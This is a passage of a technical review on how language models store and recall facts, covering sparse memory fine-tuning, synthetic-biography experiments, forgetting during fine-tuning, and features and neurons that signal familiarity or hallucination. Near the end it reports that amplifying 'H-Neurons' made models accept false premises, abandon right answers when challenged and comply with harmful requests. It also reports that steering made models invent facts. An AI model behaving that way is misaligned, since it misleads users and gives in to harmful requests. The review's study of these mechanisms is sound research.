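Another way to deal with moving circuits is to build a model with an obvious place to store new facts. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model at Meta. They replaced the MLP in layer 12 of 22 with a memory layer, a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. An ordinary MLP uses all its weights for every token, whereas a memory layer compares the token's vector with the keys, picks the 32 best matches for each of four heads, and outputs a weighted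 average of their values.

Training only the slots that a new fact reads still caused a lot of forgetting, because some slots help with grammar or other general tasks. Lin and colleagues therefore looked for slots that are specific to the new text. They borrowed a formula that search engines use to find the characteristic words of a document, called TF-IDF:

$$s(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

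Here $c(i)$ is how often the model reads slot $i$ while processing the current batch, $|B|$ is the number of background batches (1,000, drawn from ordinary web text), and $n_i$ is the number of background batches in which the model reads the slot at least once. A slot with 5 per cent of the current batch's reads scores zero if it is also read in every background batch, while a slot with 2 per cent scores 0.02 × log(1001/10), or about 0.09, if it is read in only 9 of them. The method updates the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

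The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. To measure forgetting, they tested it on Natural Questions, a different set of factual questions. They compared sparse memory fine-tuning with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The score on Natural Questions fell by 89 per cent after full fine-tuning, 71 per cent after LoRA and 11 per cent after sparse memory fine-tuning, which learned the new facts at least as well as the other two.

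Choosing the right slots contributed to this. When Lin's group updated the same number of slots but chose those read most often, ignoring the background text, the model learned about as much but forgot more. With only 50 slots, the model also learned better when the specific slots were updated instead of the most frequently read ones. This comparison keeps the number of trained weights fixed, as a good test of localisation should.

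The method also avoids relying on outdated maps of where facts are stored. It chooses slots afresh for every batch. It freezes the keys and the layers below the memory, so the model reads the same slots for a given text throughout training. A fact therefore can't end up in a slot that the model no longer reads for that text.

It's less clear how well this works in models built without a memory. In *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) added memory layers to Qwen2.5 0.5B and trained it on a medical exam. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and TriviaQA is now the test of forgetting.

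| Method | Medical exam | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4 | 25.6 |
| Memory beside the MLP | 36.9 | 25.2 |
| Memory instead of the MLP | 35.4 | 17.9 |
| LoRA | 39.0 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 16.3 |

The added memory protected old knowledge but learned only about half as much as the alternatives, so this result is weaker than Meta's. The memory rows use a selection rule that the group devised. With Lin's rule, the version beside the MLP gained only 0.2 points on the exam, unless the researchers also trained how strongly the memory contributed. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same four researchers, reported fast learning with little forgetting when memory replaced MLP layers. But full fine-tuning learned little in that study, so it was a poor baseline.

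Lin's group acknowledge that retrieval is the natural way to supply new facts today. They hope sparse updates will also work for skills such as coding, where the right text to retrieve is harder to find, but they tested only facts.

### New facts in early, middle and late layers

Most developers can't redesign their model, so they still have to choose which existing layers to train. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether the best layers to train depend on what the model is learning. They trained LoRA modules on eight early, eight middle, eight late or all 32 layers of Llama-3.1 8B. One of the invented facts they taught the model was that the capital of Norvessa is Lumo. They then asked it what the capital is, which city Norvessa is governed from (transfer), and whether the capital is Merin (boundedness),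 to which it should answer no.

| Layers trained | Direct questions | Transfer | Boundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 32.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 |
| Middle | 38.0 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Late | 52.1 | 63.1 | 57.1 |
| All | 89.6 | 82.0 | 33.3 |

Of the three places, the late layers were the best for teaching facts, and they beat the early layers on transfer in all five models tested. But training all the layers taught the facts far better, and not only because it trained more weights. With LoRA modules a quarter of the size, which made the number of trained weights equal, it still scored 87.2 on direct questions and 86.0 on transfer. Training only the late layers did better on boundedness, but the study didn't test whether it also protected unrelated abilities.

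Results differed for other kinds of learning. Training only the early layers taught new words, such as "daxel" for a bird, nearly as well as training the whole model (97.2 against 99.7), but the learning transferred poorly. For rules of behaviour, training the late layers worked best for teaching the action, and training the middle layers worked best for teaching when not to take it. Among single regions, the middle layers gave the best transfer for rules about causes and procedures.

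The poor result for early layers is surprising because Guo's group got their best edits in the athlete experiment from layers 2 to 8 of a closely related model. But the tasks differ. Llama already has a way of looking up a famous athlete, and an edit can change what the lookup produces, but the model has nothing stored about Norvessa. Ramnauth and Scassellati also used the least training that worked when they trained all the layers. With more training, the early layers might have done as well as the others.

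Still, other work also favours later layers for adding facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) cites four studies in which editing deeper MLP or attention layers worked better than editing early MLP layers. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* criticises earlier fine-tuning methods for tuning the same layers as ROME-style editors without evidence that those layers suit fine-tuning. The layers where a model currently stores facts may therefore be the wrong ones to edit when adding new facts.

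### When an old location is still a good guide

Circuit distance probably makes maps made before fine-tuning look worse than they are, because it measures changes in connections, whereas the recipe selects which components to freeze. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tracked both while fine-tuning models on maths tasks and found that the connections changed two to three times as much as the components. So the models were often using the same components connected differently, which training only those components would still allow.

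How quickly a map goes out of date also depends on the training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) lists several studies in which fine-tuning mostly reused or strengthened existing circuits, though Wang's group point out that such studies often use tasks the model could already do. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed a circuit in OLMo 2 1B that works out who receives something in a sentence. Removing the circuit did serious damage through most of pretraining but much less after the final stage, when its measured necessity fell from 50–70 per cent to 9–13 per cent. That stage used about 51 billion tokens, far more than an ordinary fine-tuning run. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did, when both were at their best on the new task.

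One solution is to locate the components after training. Chen's group fine-tuned a model normally, located the arithmetic circuit in the result, then went back to the original model and trained only those components. This worked considerably better than training the components located in the original model. Wang and colleagues had already used a similar method on Pythia 1.4B, giving larger LoRA modules to the five layers where connections had changed most in a first run. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2 per cent, compared with 81.7 when they chose the five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the gain was only half a point. Ordinary LoRA with larger modules in every layer reached 92.7 per cent on sequences, so choosing the layers this way mainly saved parameters, and it required an extra training run.

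Sometimes circuits from related tasks can replace that extra run. For two-step arithmetic, Wang's group combined the circuits for the separate operations and reached 65.5 per cent, compared with 67.2 per cent using the task's own circuit and 62.3 per cent using random layers.

The layers that change most in training aren't always the best ones to train. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that instruction training changed the last layers of several models most. But OLMo 2 7B solved 37.5 per cent of a set of school maths problems when they trained only its middle layers, compared with 28 per cent when they applied LoRA to every layer.

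The location of a fact in the MLP layers is likely to stay roughly correct through a short fine-tuning run, especially if the layers that feed into it are frozen. For skills that depend on attention, or after long training, the location needs to be checked again. Even for facts, fine-tuning the located components beat fine-tuning random ones by only about two points in the best direct comparison, so anyone using this method should also test random components before attributing a gain to the location.

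## Synthetic biographies: how stored facts form during training

Training only selected components works with the arrangement of facts a model already has. Researchers can also study how that arrangement forms, then change the training text so that the model stores facts in a form it can use. Web text is poorly suited to this because nobody knows exactly which facts a model was trained on, how often they appeared, or in what words. So researchers write biographies of invented people and train small models on them from scratch. Ordinary training determines where these facts are stored, unlike the facts planted in LACUNA.

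### Reciting a biography without knowing the facts

In part 3.1 of their series *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. They wrote one biography per person, with a sentence for each attribute, always in the same order. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a 124-million-parameter model of the GPT-2 type on all the biographies, going through them 540 times.
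2. They fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people.
3. They asked the same questions about the other half. The model had read these people's biographies but had never seen a question about them.

After the first step, the model could recite the biographies almost perfectly, and full fine-tuning taught it nearly all the answers for the first half. It answered 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half correctly. More than half of that score came from birth dates, which always came directly after the name. A model with 682 million parameters, trained 1,350 times on each biography, also failed. Forgetting during fine-tuning doesn't explain the failure either, because LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, helped only slightly.

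Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies and kept the model and the training settings the same.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 9.7 |
| One, shuffled sentences | 4.4 |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 41 |
| Five, same sentences shuffled five ways | 70 |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6 |

The reworded biographies contain no extra facts, yet they raised accuracy from almost nothing to almost everything.

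### Where the attributes ended up

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on the frozen models. They gave a model the start of a biography, stopped just before one of the six attributes, and trained a linear classifier to predict all six from the last layer's vector at that point. They also let the probe adjust the input embeddings slightly. At the first stopping point, the model has read the person's name but none of the attributes.

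In the model trained on single biographies in a fixed order, the probe's accuracy in predicting the employer was about 2 per cent, barely better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where it rose to nearly 100 per cent. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies, its accuracy was nearly 100 per cent from the first stopping point.

The first model had evidently learned the employer from the wrong cues. By the time it had to name the employer, it had already read the birth date, birth city, university and major, which together identify the person. Training rewarded it for a high value of

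$$P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major})$$

but a question requires $P(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$. Someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied communications at MIT works for Meta, and the model can learn this without ever connecting Meta to the name Anya Briar Forger. Shuffling removes the shortcut, since the employer sometimes comes first and the model then has only the name to go on. One shuffled biography per person isn't enough, presumably because five of the six attributes still follow another one.

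A second test gave the probe only the person's full name. Across the different training sets, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions. This is a correlation, but together with the first test it is good evidence that rewording works by getting the model to attach attributes to the name. These tests locate facts by their position in the text. The probes read only the last layer, so they don't show which layers or weights hold the facts.

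A model can learn to answer questions about people who have only one biography each if its training data includes several biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, it rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent. Adding Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities improved the model's English but did not raise accuracy in this way, so the extra text apparently has to resemble the biographies.

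Another remedy, which needed no rewording, was to include questions about half of the people in the first round of training. The model then correctly answered 86.6 per cent of questions about the rest. But four out of five training entries were questions, a far larger share than in ordinary pretraining.

In part 3.2 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that even when facts were well stored, models almost never succeeded at inverse search, where the question gives the attributes and asks for the person. This is what one would expect if the model looks facts up by name, because the question doesn't contain one.

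### The plateau before the first facts

The probing experiments used finished models. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (*How do language models learn facts?*, 2025) followed models through training to see when the facts appear. They usually trained an eight-layer, 44-million-parameter model on biographies of 64,000 invented people. They generated a new biography each time a person came up, and held back some of each person's sentence templates for testing, so the model couldn't do well by reciting sentences it had seen.

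The researchers measured the model's prediction error on the words that state an attribute, and compared it with the lowest error possible without information about individuals. With 100 equally common majors, the best prediction without such information gives each major a probability of 1 per cent, so the error is $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. A lower error means that the model has stored some information about particular people.

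Training went through three phases. The model very quickly learned the general distribution of attributes and reached the no-knowledge level. It then stayed there for a time that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. After this plateau, it started to learn which attributes belonged to whom.

Zucchet and colleagues think the plateau is the time the model needs to build its recall circuit. For the model to complete "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in", the final token has to attend to the name. Training sends the error back along the same connections that carried information forward. If "in" attends only weakly to "Zhu", little of the error reaches the MLP layers at "Zhu", so those layers can't easily learn to supply the answer, "statistics".

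They tested this by saving a model's attention patterns at various points in training, then training new models from scratch with one set of saved patterns fixed throughout. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model learned without a plateau. With patterns from the first 500 or 1,000 steps, it learned more slowly than with those of an untrained network, probably because early in training the model attends to words like "degree" and too little to the name. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the attention patterns and saw learning speed up. But they replaced all the patterns at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the heads that extract facts. The evidence for those heads' role is only correlational, in that attention to the name rose during the plateau.

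### Uneven exposure and a training schedule

If the recall circuit works for everyone, the model could build it from a few people it meets often. Zucchet and colleagues therefore made some people more common than others, sampling person $i$ with probability

$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, everyone appears equally often, but at 0.7 the first person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau, whatever the number of people. Higher values made it longer, probably because the model overfitted to the few people who appeared most often.

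After the plateau, uneven exposure makes the model slow to learn people who appear rarely in the data. The researchers avoided this by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people, the final model got 94.92 per cent of attributes right. Training on fewer people throughout did less well. A model trained on only 83,000 people got 97.72 per cent of their attributes right, but only 63.26 per cent across all 128,000.

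Of the remedies in this section, the schedule is among the more plausible examples of one that came from looking inside a model, because it follows from the idea that a circuit learned from some people's biographies also works for other people's. But the plateau is also visible in an ordinary plot of the error, and anyone who noticed that it was shorter with fewer people could have tried the same schedule without knowing about attention. Allen-Zhu and Li had also already found that including celebrities in the training data helps.

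Nobody seems to have published a test of the schedule in a full-sized model trained on ordinary text, and Zucchet and colleagues call the result preliminary. Ordinary text already mentions some people far more often than others, so large models may get much of the benefit without the schedule.

### What happens when new facts arrive later

Fine-tuning a trained model on new facts often makes it worse at old ones. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) gave the standard demonstration in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using real facts and Google's PaLM 2. They asked the model each question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

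The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it gave more wrong answers to test questions that it had to answer from its earlier knowledge. A simple formula fitted the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known facts the model has fitted so far divided by the total number of fine-tuning examples, and $u$ is the same ratio for unknown facts. Fitting a set of only known facts gives an accuracy of 44.2 per cent, while fitting a set that is half unknown gives 36.4 per cent. Gekhman and colleagues found two remedies that required no knowledge of the model's internals, which were stopping training early and removing the unknown examples.

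Zucchet and colleagues saw a more drastic effect when they fine-tuned their small models on new people. Knowledge of the old people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. The models' attention patterns hardly changed, and a toy network with a single hidden layer and no attention showed the same collapse, so the new facts were probably overwriting old ones in the MLP layers. Mixing old biographies into the fine-tuning data helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial drop.

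Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed a different explanation in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which they first taught about a set of invented people. When they fine-tuned the model on questions about unfamiliar people, its attention to the name in the question weakened and its accuracy fell too. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored the attention and much of the accuracy. The damage was worst when one kind of fact, such as people's majors, was entirely new, even if new facts were only a small part of the data.

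Both explanations may be right, since Zucchet's models were trained only on biographies, while Dang's had to answer questions and reason about the answers. But Dang's study found only a correlation between attention and errors, so weaker attention could be a result of the damage rather than its cause.

### Freezing the MLP layers

If MLP layers store facts and attention retrieves them, training only the attention layers should teach a model a new task without teaching it new facts. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using Qwen2.5 1.5B with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The table shows percentage accuracy after fine-tuning.

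| Layers trained | Unknown facts in the training data | Known facts not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 1.0 | 93.1 |
| MLP | 94.1 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 78.0 |
| All, with known facts only | not trained | 95.8 |

The attention layers learned how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts, and the model kept nearly all its old knowledge. LoRA, which also restricts how the weights can change, protected old facts much less well, so the benefit probably doesn't come just from training less of the model. This is one of the clearest cases where knowing roughly where facts are stored leads to a useful training decision, although it doesn't help someone who wants the model to learn the new facts.

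Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation for that purpose, a method that does not use information about where the model stores facts. They trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, and then continued training on all the facts while penalising the model if its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned the new facts almost as well as before and still got 91 per cent of the old ones right.

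They also compared the methods on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. The first column of figures gives the percentage of the model's responses that a larger model preferred in a standard comparison.

| Training | Preferred responses | Old facts correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.5 | 79.5 |
| Attention layers only | 47.2 | 86.0 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 |

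Training only the attention layers kept slightly more facts but made a worse assistant. Most developers would probably choose self-distillation.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the forgetting with the same kind of overlap that makes a ROME edit spill over. If a training step teaches the model answer $a$ for a subject with key $k_j$, the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject with key $k_h$ changes by approximately

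$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the vector that the model uses to score answer $y$, and $\bar u$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. Teaching the model that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece should therefore push Milan towards Greece too, if the two names have similar keys.

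To test this, the researchers taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places. Accuracy on old facts fell by 10.3 points when the names resembled those of real cities, but only by 2.1 when they were random identifiers. Partly random names caused a drop between the two. With a million places, the drop was 39 points for city-like names and at most 4 for identifiers. The model learned all the new facts in every case, so the drop wasn't simply due to a lack of capacity.

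The theory is only qualitative, as the researchers say. It predicts that forgetting grows with the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with old ones. The average similarity to real cities was 0.71 for city-like names and 0.45 for identifiers. By that formula, a million identifiers should do far more damage than 10,000 city-like names, but they did less. The researchers measured similarity in the last layer, and it may not reflect the overlap that causes forgetting.

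### Rewriting text for real models

Allen-Zhu and Li recommended that developers use small models to rewrite rare but important training text. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this idea in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia articles, then asked it 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in the articles. Each kind of rewriting they tested produced about 4 billion words.

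| Training text | Obscure questions correct (%) | Financial questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original articles, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 66.3 | 25.2 |
| None, but the right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 44.4 |

The financial questions come from a separate test, for which the model studied company reports. In Active Reading, a model proposes ways to study a document, such as linking it to other knowledge or testing itself, then uses each one to write new text.

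Paraphrasing clearly helped, but much less than in the synthetic biographies, and results soon stopped improving as the team generated more text. The team suspects that a model can paraphrase a document in only so many ways. Putting the right document in the prompt worked as well as Active Reading on the obscure questions and much better on the financial ones, but someone has to find that document first.

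The Meta team then generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them answered factual questions better than the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. At first, the model recalled each article less well as the team added more. After trying different settings, the team fixed this by raising the learning rate and mixing in more ordinary text.

At least one commercial developer has also used rewording to train a large model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with a trillion parameters, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), its developer, Moonshot, rephrased factual text so that the training data would include the same fact several times in different words, and this improved the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

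Developers could almost certainly have discovered the benefits of rewording by trial and error. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that others had already found such changes to training text useful, and their accuracy figures would have justified the advice without any probes. The Meta team took its study strategies from how people learn. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026), which combines generated questions with generated documents, cites the findings on storage and use of knowledge as a likely explanation, after the fact, for its success. *SPA* (2026) and *AFCS* (2026) work on the text alone. *SPA* expands a small set of documents with carefully designed prompts, and *AFCS* lists the facts in a text and then generates new text about each one.

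The probes explain why fine-tuning can come too late, once the model has tied facts to the wrong cues. Knowing this could keep a developer from trying more fine-tuning on those facts. The probes might also help to identify which facts need rewriting, but none of these projects seems to have used them that way.

Even the largest models can store a fact but fail to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that frontier models had encoded nearly all the facts in the study's benchmark but often failed to recall them. When the models reasoned before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the facts they had otherwise missed, with no change to the training data or the weights.

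## Features that signal whether a name is familiar

Ideally, a model that can't recall a fact would say so instead of making up an answer. To do that, it needs an internal signal of whether it has stored anything about the subject. Researchers have found such a signal at the subject's name. It might help a user decide whether to trust an answer, though it doesn't contain the fact itself. Researchers can also turn the signal up or down to see whether the model declines to answer more or less often.

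### Sparse autoencoders and familiar names

Since single neurons can be hard to interpret, researchers often look for directions in the residual stream instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of such directions, called features, and rewrites each residual-stream vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, $a_j(x)$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training penalises the error in reconstructing $x$ and the number of active features. Researchers work out what a feature represents from the texts that activate it. They can also add a multiple of $d_j$ to the residual stream while the model runs, which is called steering.

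Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used this tool on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they dropped the cases in between.

They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name. A feature's separation score is the share of unknown names that activate it minus the share of known names that do, or the reverse for a feature that signals familiarity. A feature active on 80 per cent of unknown names and 10 per cent of known ones would score 0.7. They ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of subject, so that a feature that detects only unknown basketball players, for example, would rank low.

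The features that best separated known names from unknown ones were in the middle layers, around layer 9 of 26 in the smaller model. Each was active almost only on known names or almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine" activated the top known-name feature, while "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine" activated the top unknown-name feature. The unknown-name features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

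Such features could be responding to odd spelling rather than unfamiliarity. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this in Bielik, a family of Polish models, using two measures of how concentrated a layer's activity is. One measure is $\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is neuron $i$'s share of the layer's total squared activation. It equals 1 if a single neuron accounts for all the activity and 0.01 if 100 neurons share it equally.

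The better of the two measures separated famous athletes from real but obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Odd spelling can't explain this, because all the names were real. But the measures also separated obscure athletes from invented ones at 0.70 to 0.82, while a pure signal of familiarity should score about 0.5. The form of a name therefore seems to have some effect too.

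### Steering refusals and invented answers

Ferrando's group next tested whether the features affect what a model does. They used the chat version of Gemma 2, which Google had trained to decline some questions it couldn't answer. When they asked it for the birth date of Wilson Brown, a made-up player, it replied that it didn't have access to such information. After they turned up the known-name feature, it called Brown a professional baseball player and gave a birth date of August 1, 1994.

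They repeated this with 100 questions about unknown subjects. In the 2-billion-parameter model, turning up the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, while turning up the known-name feature made it decline slightly less often. The unknown-name feature also made the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. In another test, they changed every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along the unknown-name direction:

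$$W' = W - W d^\top d$$

where $d$ is the direction as a row vector of length 1. The model then declined much less often. This is probably better evidence than the steering that the model normally uses this direction, because the steering added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which Google had not yet taught to decline questions, but their features controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably used a familiarity signal that already existed. If so, developers might only need to teach a model to decline when the signal is weak, without also teaching it which names it knows.

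The features also affect recall. The attention heads that extract a subject's attributes paid less attention to unknown names than to known ones. Turning up the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and turning up the known-name feature increased it. But steering only slightly changed what the model said about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones.

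### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025 Anthropic researchers described how a similar signal affects refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to trace how features influence each other on a given prompt. When they had Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it answered pickleball. When they asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, it said it could find no record of such a person.

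"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names make them more active. When Haiku is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". In this account, the model declines unless it recognizes something familiar, so it doesn't need to detect its own ignorance.

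The researchers tested the account by changing the features directly. Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical".

This arrangement can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. Several of the known-entity features from the Jordan prompt were active, though more weakly. Suppressing them strongly enough made the "can't answer" features more active, and Haiku declined to answer. Haiku also declined when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, but turning up the known-answer features made it invent a paper.

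These experiments support the account, but they cover only a few prompts. The changes had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity, and turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make Haiku decline the Jordan question. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy intervention wouldn't be a good repair, since it would presumably make Haiku decline questions about Karpathy that it could answer.

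### Familiarity without the right fact

The Karpathy error illustrates the main objection to using these features as a guide to truth. A model may have seen a name thousands of times without learning the fact a user wants. Brzezinka measured how often this happens by asking each of four Bielik models who 42 famous Polish athletes are, five times per athlete. A model was counted as knowing an athlete only if all five answers were right.

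| Model size | AUROC, famous against invented athletes | Correct, strict grading | Correct, lenient grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model had an almost perfect signal of which athletes were famous, but hardly any of its answers about them were entirely correct. It often identified an athlete correctly and then added an invented achievement. The strict grading also marked some answers wrong because they were cut off, so the lenient figures are probably fairer, but under either grading the signal of fame was far more accurate than the answers. Among the famous athletes, the concentration measures separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the model's uncertainty about its first word did.

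Familiarity is still related to accuracy when the names vary widely in fame. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) grouped 1,200 real Polish people and places by Wikipedia page views. Bielik 11B's familiarity signal rose with page views. Its accuracy on a sample of the names rose too, from 6 per cent in the least viewed tenth to 68 per cent in the most viewed. The signal also helped to predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the kind of subject. In Gemma 4 and Qwen3, which their developers did not adapt specially to Polish, the signal separated real names from invented ones but varied little with popularity.

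Current commercial models also make mistakes when reporting whether a name is familiar. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that predicts whether the model's answer is right. They compared feature activity at the end of the question for right and wrong answers, leaving out cases where the model declined to answer. The best feature in the first-generation Gemma 2B chat model had an AUROC of 0.732. It was also active on text about unknown causes and undisclosed information, so it may represent uncertainty in general. Predicting correctness is more useful than detecting familiarity, but this feature is much less accurate than the signal for known names.

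### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a signal of wrong answers in individual MLP neurons. They asked each model questions from TriviaQA ten times and kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured its contribution at the words of the answer:

$$c_j = \frac{\|z_j v_j\|}{\|m\|}$$

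where $z_j$ is the neuron's activation, $v_j$ its value vector and $m$ the output of the whole MLP layer. They then trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-Neurons. They make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, and in Gemma 3 4B there are only about 35 of them.

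In six models, the classifiers detected wrong answers on TriviaQA with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They also worked on biomedical questions, and on questions about invented things in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy was 43 per cent, worse than guessing. The classifiers also worked in the base models, which suggests that the signal, like the one for familiar names, forms before chat training.

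The random neurons are a useful control for the choice of neurons, but they don't show whether the H-Neurons predict errors better than a classifier that uses all the neurons, or than the probability that the model assigns to its own answer.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, abandon a right answer when challenged, and comply with harmful requests. They concluded that the neurons represent "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they seem to want even when it isn't true. But they found that suppressing the neurons was not enough to control hallucination while keeping the model useful.

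Tests in 2026 mostly confirmed that such neurons can predict errors but cast doubt on how specific they are. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six domains and five models. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on questions from the domain they were trained on, but 0.563 on other domains. However, the domains included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerable code, where a wrong answer isn't quite a hallucination.

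*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of factual questions. In Gemma 3 4B, classifiers trained on any one set performed above chance on the other two, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868. The signal may therefore generalize fairly well across factual questions but not to other tasks.

The choice of neurons was somewhat arbitrary. Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma, and the activity of 19 of them correlated strongly with that of neurons the classifier had left out. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one and discards the rest, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. No neuron was selected for all three datasets. A classifier can still be useful, but the neurons it selects aren't the only location of hallucination.

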